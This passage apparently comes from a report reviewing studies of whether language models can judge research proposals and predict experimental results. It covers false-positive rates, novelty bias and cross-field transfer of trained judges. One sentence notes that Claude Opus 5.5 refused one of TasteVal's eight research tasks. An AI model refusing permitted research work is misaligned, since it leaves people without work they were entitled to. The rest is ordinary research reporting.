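The conference reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so they may have marked down proposals that would have seemed sound without the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. With the standard prompt, the models' average false-positive rate was 64.8% against these new labels and 65.3% against the reviewers' labels for the same proposals. The reviewers' access to the results therefore does not explain why the models approved unsound proposals.

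The published percentages also let us calculate how well the researchers themselves predicted the reviewers' labels. They kept 69 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers found sound (58%) and only 17 of the 208 unsound ones (8%). GPT-5.4 kept about as many of the sound proposals (56%), but 27% of the unsound ones. The researchers' *d* was about 1.6, higher than any model's, though Opus 4.6 came fairly close at 1.3 with the standard prompt. So proposals contain enough information for a reader to reject most of the unsound ones and still keep more than half of the sound ones.

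Noisy labels don't explain the strict prompt's rejections either. If reviewers had wrongly approved many papers, the models should at least have kept the ones ICLR chose for special presentation. With the strict prompt, they rejected 61.3% of those papers, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

Leakage would probably have made the models look better than they are, since a model that remembered a paper's rejection could have rejected the proposal from memory. The false-positive rate was slightly higher (77.5%) when Ho and colleagues used only 2026 submissions and models whose training had ended before those papers appeared. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point.

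Larger models were not less optimistic. In the Qwen3.5 family, the false-positive rate rose from 69% at 2 billion parameters to 81% at 35 billion. A version of the 35-billion-parameter model without the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable gave almost the same results, so that training does not appear to explain the optimism.

Models might also judge by superficial features such as length. A rule that sorted proposals only by length kept 63.3% of the sound ones and 41.5% of the unsound ones, which gives a *d* of about 0.55. With the standard prompt, ten of the 12 models did better and two did worse. Length therefore does help predict soundness in this collection, but most of the models were using more than length.

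Searching the literature did not help much. Ho and colleagues tried ScholarEval, a system that looks up earlier work on each method in a proposal and scores the proposal from 0 to 10. It gave nearly every proposal at least 7. Raising the threshold to 8 made the filter more balanced, but it still kept 65.7% of the unsound proposals, compared with 73.3% of the sound ones. Its *d* was only about 0.2, whereas ordinary prompts reached 0.6 to 0.7 on the same proposals. Knowing the earlier work seems to matter less than examining the experimental plan, at least for judging soundness.

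### Ratings that avoid the extremes

All of these proposals were about machine learning. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* covers biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The researchers took 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) and had a model extract the puzzle each one addressed. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses to solve the puzzles. Each preprint's author received five hypotheses to rate from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and was also asked how willing they would be to pursue each one. 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

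Three models rated the same hypotheses using the same definitions and scales: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the three qualities. The scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, but the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use 1 and 9 when an idea deserved it increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

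Generous scoring alone can't explain such low correlations, because adding two points to every score doesn't change a correlation. Bunched scores can partly explain them, because a judge that uses only two or three whole numbers gives the same score to ideas of quite different quality. The researchers therefore also tested the judges on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, using pairs where a scientist had preferred one hypothesis to the other. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the scientist.

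| Judge | Quality | Scoring each hypothesis separately | Comparing the two directly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| o4-mini Deep Research | Novelty | 43% | 61% |
| | Feasibility | 41% | 59% |
| | Probability | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Novelty | 41% | 55% |
| | Feasibility | 40% | 56% |
| | Probability | 48% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Novelty | 30% | 53% |
| | Feasibility | 36% | 58% |
| | Probability | 43% | 60% |

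The separate scores did worse than guessing mainly because giving both hypotheses the same score counted as failing to pick the scientist's favourite. Direct comparison removed these ties and raised accuracy to 53–61%. However, a judge's answer could change when the researchers swapped the two hypotheses, or asked whether B was worse than A instead of whether A was better than B.

The survey shows both faults. Comparing ideas directly fixes the bunching of scores, but the language models still only weakly distinguish better ideas from worse ones. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the scientists' ratings. But a small model trained on part of those ratings predicted the rest better than the language models did, so the language models missed a pattern in them. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have lowered their ratings, though it would have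 affected all five hypotheses alike.

All three judges date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. GPT-6 Astra reached a correlation of 0.59 with experts in *InsightPro*, so 0.35 is not a general limit, although that study used a different field and different ideas. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on a general test that did not involve research ideas. Swapping the order of two answers reversed 32% of a very small model's verdicts, but only 12–15% of the strongest judges' verdicts. Better models will therefore probably give more consistent comparisons, but a filter should still show them each pair in both orders.

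Schopf and Färber found the same avoidance of extremes when models judged novelty. Their benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions, with grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative) based on reviewers' scores. Seven models graded the 277 ideas in the test set and received the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers for each one. They mostly answered 3 or 4. Fifteen of the ideas had a reviewer-based grade of 1, and no model gave any of them a 1.

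Schopf and Färber's measure for exact grades runs from 0 to 100 and weights all five grades equally. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2, but picking grades at random would have scored about 18.5. The models' grades were off by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average, while answering 3 every time would have been off by 0.86.

These RINoBench figures clearly show that models misplace ideas on the scale, but not how well they would rank the same ideas. A judge that graded every idea exactly one point too high (leaving the 5s at 5) would be wrong by 0.88 points on average, about as much as the real models, yet it would still put a 2 below a 3 and a 3 below a 4.

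### Whose ideas look more novel

In the survey, two of the judges also rated the scientists' own hypotheses alongside the models' hypotheses for the same 5,000 puzzles. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' hypotheses scored 2–4% higher on feasibility and probability, but the difference was not significant.

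This preference may be justified. Blinded experts in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues also judged AI ideas more novel, and the survey included no such blind comparison. An equal bonus for every AI proposal does no harm when models wrote all the proposals. But if human and AI proposals compete for the same ten trials, the bonus pushes out human proposals, and a quota doesn't prevent this.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* compares judges with blinded experts. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer-science papers. Models read the earlier work that a paper built on, and each wrote five research questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored the questions from 0 to 3 on qualities such as non-obviousness, and the researchers compared the best of each model's five with the question that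 the paper's authors pursued.

When Gemini scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question beat the authors' on non-obviousness 44.5% of the time and tied 48.4% of the time. When Gemini saw all the questions together, GPT-5.5's best question won 79.3% of the time. Two experts compared 50 of these pairs and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Who compared the 50 pairs | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
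|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' preference is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat the authors' one question. A judge that scored questions at random, without ties, would prefer the best of the five to the authors' question 83% of the time (five times in six). Gemini's 82% could therefore come largely from comparing the best of five questions with a single one.

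That still doesn't make Gemini a good judge, since random scores are no better than biased ones. A judge and an expert would agree on 19–36% of the pairs by chance, depending on which two are compared and how often each preferred either side overall. They agreed on 22–40%, only two to four percentage points more than chance in each case. The two experts agreed on 60%, about ten points above chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judges could barely tell which of the authors' questions the experts would prefer. This is a failure of discrimination, because choosing between questions side by side doesn't involve a threshold.

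### Flaws that models notice but don't count

Models may approve weak ideas because they overlook the flaws, or because they notice the flaws but give them too little weight. Some evidence supports the second explanation.

Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures of success with ones from an unrelated field. A similar change to one of the ministry's proposals would be to measure methane with a reading test. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions, so it can detect when an experiment doesn't fit its hypothesis, at least when the mismatch is obvious.

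Subtler gaps were judged less strictly. One unsound proposal was for a speech system that learns from sound and video but needs only one of them when in use. The system was supposed to run more efficiently than one that uses both, but the proposal listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the proposal highly. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover efficiency implicitly. Ho and colleagues suspect that familiar datasets and a long list of comparisons outweigh flaws the models have already identified, but this is based on a handful of examples.

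The explanations in RINoBench show a similar gap. GPT-5's explanations included about 90% of the reasons that reviewers had given for considering parts of an idea already known, yet it never correctly gave an idea the lowest grade. (Another model did the matching, and GPT-5 also gave many reasons that the reviewers had not, so the 90% may be somewhat generous.)

If the problem lies in the weighing, asking a model about a specific weakness may work better than asking for an overall verdict. The experts in RQ-Bench had complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to a single earlier paper. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate this weakness from 0 to 3, where lower is better, the authors' questions averaged 0.47. The models' questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55, even though only the best of each five counted. Gemini thus agreed with the experts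 about this weakness, although it had hardly affected Gemini's novelty ratings.

The ministry could therefore ask its judge whether a proposal's trial would measure the methane that reaches the air, and set its own rule that a "no" means rejection. The loudspeaker proposal would fail if its trial only counted bubbles. To write such a rule, somebody has to know beforehand which flaws justify rejection, which is easier for rice than for a field where few people have tried anything.

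## Can models predict which ideas will work?

When a model and an expert disagree about a proposal, only a trial can show which is right. Some researchers therefore test models against experimental results instead of expert opinions. They describe an experiment to a model, withhold the result, and check whether the model can predict it.

### Picking the winning method

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tests whether models can predict which AI research ideas will work. Each question states a goal, such as tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and describes two methods for reaching it. The judge must pick the method that did better when researchers tried both.

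The pairs came from papers at ten AI conferences. A language model took the methods and their scores from each paper and summarised the methods without their results. Authors tend to describe rival methods briefly, and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarised each rival from the paper that introduced it. Both scores in a pair had to come from the same paper, because test conditions may differ between papers. Each pair had to have scores on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and over four rounds of spot checks the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

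The judge was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose training text ended in mid-2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after that. Wen and colleagues trained the model further on 6,000 other pairs and gave it a search agent, which looked for earlier papers on similar methods or on parts of the new one. On 600 pairs, search helped GPT-4.1 without the extra training only when the agent summarised whole papers. The model scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% when the agent used only abstracts, and 53.0% when it summarised whole papers.

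On the full test set, the trained judge picked the winner 77.0% of the time, up from 51.9% before training. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did no better than guessing, even with the same search agent. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that training also let a much smaller model outperform GPT-5 on a similar task.

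The untrained models may have been better at predicting than those scores suggest. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score only 25%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer with the order on a fifth of the pairs, its 51.9% would mean it got about 65% of the others right. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better predictions.

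Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 researchers in language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained judge was right on 64.4%. That gap is only seven pairs, so luck could plausibly explain it. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the human score to just 60.0%. The researchers hardly agreed with one another. They sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time.

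Authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a judge could do well with the shortcut of always choosing the newer method. The trained judge was about as accurate when the older method had won, which suggests it wasn't using this shortcut. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method did not mislead it either. It somewhat favoured longer and more specialised descriptions. Wen and colleagues had a model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the judge was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser.

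### Ideas nobody had published

The study's most relevant test for a filter is also its smallest. Wen and colleagues took unpublished ideas from the experiment in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out human and AI proposals, and paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat. After removing ties, they had 33 pairs, and the trained judge got 63.6% of them right.

These pairs resemble the ministry's problem in ways that the published pairs do not. No model could have read the ideas or their results online. About half the ideas came from a generator. The pairs include all the failures, whereas authors mostly publish methods that worked. The ministry, too, needs to know whether a proposal would beat what farmers already do.

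The 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas comes from 21 correct answers on 33 pairs, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 47% to 78%. That range includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% scored on the published pairs, so we can't tell whether the judge beat chance or whether it did worse on unpublished ideas. The score also depends on how many of the new ideas worked. If 21 of the 33 had failed to beat the existing method, a judge that rejected every new idea would also have scored 63.6%.

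### Forecasts by the models of late 2026

Newer models can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight old contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. The tasks included predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. For each contest, three models proposed and carried out changes to a middling program. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes look reasonable but make the program worse, so that the collection would include plenty of failures.

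Five models then predicted the program's new score after each of 269 changes. They saw the old program, its score, the idea and the altered code. The table shows how closely their predictions followed the real changes in score, and how often they correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. (The correlations are the square roots of the published figures for variance explained.)

| Model | Correlation with the real change | Right direction |
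|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 69% |

If the ministry had a judge with a correlation of 0.70, the winner from 1,000 proposals would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.9 at a correlation of 0.59. But a filter would probably do worse than these models did. The models judged a pool that included deliberately bad ideas, which made it more varied and therefore easier to judge. Someone who knew only which changes were meant to fail could have correctly predicted the direction of the effect for up to 74% of the changes. The three strongest models also did worse when they saw the idea without the code, and the ministry's proposals come without a finished trial design. The contests were also old and public, so the models may have read about what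 worked in them.

Accuracy also varied from task to task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variance on one task but only 2% on another, which involved identifying plants from their leaves. For a task about predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, one idea was to tell the program whether the giver's name was known, which presumably almost gives the answer away. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would raise the score by 2.96 standard deviations, close to the actual rise of 2.75. On a task about dog breeds, it predicted that a stronger penalty against complicated solutions would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

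All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This underestimation matters less for ranking proposals than for deciding whether the best one is worth a trial. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models overestimated their own ideas, so using the same model to generate and judge ideas may do little harm here.

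Each change ran only once, for at most 15 minutes, so noise in the results may explain some of the models' errors, and nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster would have scored.

### Judging with feedback

Researchers rarely have to predict everything in advance, because they can choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments this way on eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing text for training a language model.

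The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. This keeps coding skill from being mistaken for good judgment about experiments. Each attempt may use one powerful processor for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts, at least two per task, had the same limits and coding model, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

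Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing models and experts needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between tasks and there were only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one). An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

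That result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could choose ten rice proposals out of a thousand. In TasteVal, a poor first experiment takes a few hours, and the model learns something from it. If one idea in five works and each test clearly shows whether it did, even random choice would find a working idea after five tests on average. But the ministry has to choose its ten trials before it sees any results. Running them one after another would provide feedback, but could take ten years at one growing season per trial.

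Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction on its own, which gives a better idea of how much of the skill carries over. They took 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks and asked models to predict each one's score, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. The simplest forecast, that the score would not change, missed by 0.61 of a typical step between experiments. Even a perfect forecaster would miss by at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

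Models' foresight has also improved more slowly than their efficiency. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. The two scales are not directly comparable, but recent gains in efficiency don't show how fast filters will improve. The prediction test was also easier than filtering, because the models could see at least two earlier scores.

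TasteVal has other limits that matter for a filter. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the model is given its problem, so the test doesn't measure whether it can tell which problems are worth solving. The tasks also have quick, clear scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had not faced this harder version. Success also did not require unprecedented ideas. Most of the 540 final submissions by models either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, and none of the submissions by models or experts contained a component that was new to the literature.

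The models were also weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for such variation. A ministry that used such a model to interpret its field trials might credit a new method with gains that came from a wet summer.

### Predicting what people will do

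Outside machine learning, models have had some of their best results predicting experiments on people. In the early studies, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did about as well as human forecasters. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested it on 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative range of Americans with and without each treatment, and the difference was its predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat the human forecasts.

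*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so one model's success is weak evidence that another will succeed.

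GPT-4 did less well when the result depended on a combination of causes. The paper *The AI interviewer* describes a project in which GPT-4 simulated participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In rice farming, for example, a drainage method might work on clay but not on sand.

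Field experiments test people in their ordinary lives and are closer to what a ministry does. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had language models predict the outcomes of 276 of them, with roughly 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that the predictions were worse for studies of gender and for countries outside the West. The experiments had already been published, so the models might have memorized some of the outcomes.

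In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) reduced that risk by using only papers whose results came out after the models' training ended. The models had no web access. They read the plans economists had registered before their studies and predicted the size of each effect. GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions about 21 papers, and half were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect.

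Most of the effects were small, so simple guesses also came close. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. By average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, GPT-6 Astra did 39% better than that guess and 47% better than always predicting no effect. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same results, so we don't know whether an economist would have done as well.

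The models also gave a range for each prediction, meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges did so about that often, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict. A ministry could use such ranges to run trials where the forecast is least certain. But a few papers accounted for much of the total error. If those were the studies with unusually large effects, the forecasts would be weakest for the ideas that are most important for a filter to find.

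Models have also forecast which new products people will pay for. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, in autumn 2025. Models and people read the same 500-word summaries, with names and current funding removed, and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers posted every forecast publicly before the outcomes were known, so the answers could not have come from memory or a web search.

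Nineteen models compared every pair of projects in both orders. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. Three investors with business-school training had correlations from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best of them ordered 67% of the pairs correctly. A ranking built from the choices of 346 managers had a correlation of 0.19. Combining several models, or models and people, did not beat Gemini alone.

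With 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), especially since Gemini was the best of 19 models. However, several versions of GPT-5 also scored between 0.67 and 0.71. General ability did not predict rank well. The Claude models ranked near the bottom among the models, and one of Google's small Gemma models beat a Gemma model nearly seven times its size.

Money raised on Kickstarter mostly measures how attractive a project looks to the public, often before the product is finished. A well-presented loudspeaker for rice fields might raise a lot even if it didn't work. The study is therefore good evidence that models can judge appeal to buyers, but it doesn't test whether they can tell if a device will work.

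### Predicting what happens in the laboratory

Language models had an early success in predicting laboratory results in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question pairs an original abstract with a version whose result was altered. People chose the version they thought was real, and a model's answer was the version to which it assigned a higher probability as text. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, models were right 81% of the time, neuroscientists 63%, and a model with extra training in neuroscience 86%.

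BrainBench is easier than judging a proposal, because one of the two abstracts contains the true result. A model can look for the abstract whose parts fit together, while a model filtering proposals has only the plan. Wen and colleagues call the task easy and note that even a small model from 2023 can score above 80% with extra training. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did very well, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. Their predictions can still be correct, but this finding makes it harder to attribute them to an understanding of the brain.

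Models did much worse when they had to produce the result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, some required a number within an accepted range, and others required a description. The 15 models, which could not search the web, got between 14% and 26% right. Experts answering questions from their own specialities got about 20%. If each multiple-choice question had one correct option, guessing on those questions alone would have scored roughly 10–13% overall.

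The best models slightly outscored the experts, but the experts were much better at knowing when they could be right. They rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how they rated a question. The experts' answers would be far more useful to a ministry that can run ten trials, because it could rely on their answers in the predictable cases and test the others.

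Experts and models together might predict better than either alone. Models were more accurate on questions that experts had called predictable, so an agronomist could mark the proposals on which a model's forecast deserves some trust. Background facts chosen by experts also raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been surpassed, so newer models may be more accurate and better at judging how reliable their own forecasts are.

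Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* that the form of a question can affect accuracy as much as the field. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from eight disciplines into several kinds of question. When a question assumed that researchers would solve a problem and listed four possible approaches, GPT-5.4 picked the one that had worked 79.2% of the time. When a question asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time. None of the six models exceeded 52.6% on these date questions, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57.0%.

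In one advance, researchers found that a certain type of drug that acts on the same receptor as morphine could strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by the end of 2025, partly because the claim was so new and specific. It also answered "yes" for an altered version of the claim, in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief.

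The ministry can't be sure that any of its proposals works, so it needs an answer to the kind of question on which GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. But the test may understate how well models can answer it. A "no" can mean either that an idea would fail or that nobody will try it in time, and the ministry only needs to predict the first because it can decide what to try. GPT-5.4 was also right only about half the time on advances from before its training ended, some of which it had probably read about. The way the questions were written may therefore partly explain its low score on later advances.

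## Does a judge trained in one field work in another?

Training can turn a mediocre judge into a good one, but it takes thousands of ideas with known outcomes, and the agriculture ministry doesn't have these for rice. It could instead use a judge trained on computer science or psychology. Whether that would help depends on transfer, meaning how much of its accuracy a judge keeps in a field, period or measure of quality it was not trained on.

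In the studies so far, judges trained in one field have kept some of their skill in others. But in those new fields they have done only about as well as leading general-purpose models not trained as judges.

### From computer science to physics

In the largest test (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, 2026), Tong, Li and colleagues trained judge models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from arXiv, an online archive of mostly physics, mathematics and computer science papers. The papers in each pair were on the same narrow subject and from the same period, but one had clearly more citations. The judge read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked a winner. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and adjusted the model to make them more likely.

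Abstracts usually summarise a paper's results, so this judge had an easier task than a filter for untested ideas would have. Citations are also a weak label for an idea's quality, but they are plentiful in many fields, which makes them convenient for studying transfer.

The main test had 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge had not seen in training. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right paper both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. A judge that always picked the first paper would score 0%, and one that chose arbitrarily but picked the same paper both times would score 50%.

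To measure transfer, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science alone. The other fields were unfamiliar to these judges only in that they had not been trained to judge papers in them. This training raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, from 69.7% to 76.4% across all fields. Training on every field raised it to 82.7%.

A quarter of those test pairs were also from computer science. The table shows accuracy on the other 752 pairs, calculated from the published scores for each field.

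| Model | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.9% | 71.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.8% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1% | 66.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 68.5% | 74.3% | 82.4% |

For the 30-billion-parameter model, about two-fifths of the benefit of training carried over to the new fields. The largest Qwen2.5 model did as well in those fields as if it had been trained on them. Size may explain the difference, though two model families are too few to be sure. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models lost less of the benefit in new fields.

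The judges trained on computer science had only about a tenth as many training pairs as the others, but that probably isn't why the 30-billion-parameter model fell short in new fields. It scored 82.7% in computer science, close to the 83.5% scored by the judge trained on all fields.

Some of the gain comes from models learning to pick the same paper whichever order the pair is shown in, rather than from better judgment of science. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training, so it must have chosen mostly by position. Training on computer science raised its score in physics to 52.4%, about what it would get from arbitrary but consistent choices. Consistency alone could also explain the 30-billion-parameter model's six-point gain in the new fields, if it reversed itself on about 12% of the pairs before training and settled them at random afterward. It could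 explain the 32-billion-parameter model's 17-point gain only if nearly all that model's earlier errors were reversals. That is implausible, so this model probably did learn something about papers that also holds outside computer science.

### Biology papers from another archive

Tong and colleagues also took the judges trained on all the arXiv fields and tested them on 160 pairs of biology papers from the archive bioRxiv. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 70.6%, up from 65.0% without training. That gain is only nine pairs, and the 95% interval for the final score runs from about 63% to 77%.

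These pairs should have been easier to judge, because the more-cited paper had at least four times as many citations as the other, compared with at least twice as many in the main test. Yet the judge scored 12 points lower than on arXiv papers. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, which had moved easily from computer science to physics, scored only 68.1%.

The training pairs included arXiv's section on quantitative biology, which covers subjects such as genomics and neuroscience, although Tong and colleagues describe biology as entirely absent from the training data. So the test partly measured transfer to a new archive, with more laboratory work and fewer equations, and only partly transfer to a new subject.

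### Papers from after the training

A field can also become unfamiliar to a judge as new work appears. Tong and colleagues trained their judges on papers up to the end of 2024, then tested them on 904 pairs from 2025. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 83.1%, as well as it did on older papers. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December 2025. Those papers appeared after the underlying model's release, so that score can't be due to its general training including them.

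Judges built on older models had larger drops in score on recent papers. The four larger Qwen2.5 judges, built on models released in September 2024, scored 7 to 8 points lower on the 2025 papers than on the main test. They had trained on the same citation pairs as the Qwen3 judges, so the difference probably comes from the knowledge in the underlying models. A model trained on little text about the topics of 2025 may be unable to identify which of them are attracting attention, and further training on older citations doesn't supply that information.

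In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found a larger effect of time when they used a different label, the standing of the journal that published a paper. A judge trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 assigned 46.7% of papers from after June 2025 to the correct tier out of four. A judge trained on recent papers got 58.3% right, and guessing would get 25%. The older judge put about 50% too many papers in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards, because journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share. If so, the older judge could still rank papers, but its threshold for the top tier was out of date.

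### Leaderboards outside language processing

Mule and colleagues trained judges on benchmark scores from public leaderboards, rather than on citations or journals, which reflect how people received a paper. Their 8-billion-parameter model learned from 10,619 pairs of language-processing methods and beat GPT-5 in that field.

They then tested it on 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards in areas it had not been trained on, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The papers dated from 2024 or later. A third test used 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected independently from several areas of AI. The table includes a second version of the judge, which Mule and colleagues trained to write out its reasoning first. For all the scores, a pair counts as correct only if the judge gives the right answer in both orders.

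| Judge | Language processing | Other areas | Independent set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained, answers directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained, reasons first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

The fall from 77.1% to 45.7% overstates how much the judge lost by changing fields. GPT-5, which was not trained to judge a particular field, also fell by 15 points, so the new pairs must be harder. One reason is that the language-processing pairs had clear winners, with scores roughly one to three standard deviations apart, while the new set included pairs that were close. The loss from changing fields is better measured by the trained judge's 16-point lead over GPT-5, which disappeared.

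The results on the independent set are more encouraging. The version that reasons first scored 67.5% without any training on those pairs, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1, a much larger model that could look up papers. Wen and colleagues' judge, which had trained on pairs like these, scored 77.0% on 1,585 of them. But these pairs were still about AI methods, so they tested how well the judge handles a new collection of pairs more than how well it handles a new field.

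The version that transferred best gave poor reasons for its choices. Mule and colleagues report that its explanations were often little more than claims such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Nearly all their trained judges favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. This habit helps on a leaderboard, where later methods usually beat earlier ones in any field, but it would not help a ministry choose among a thousand proposals written at the same time.

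### From management to other social sciences

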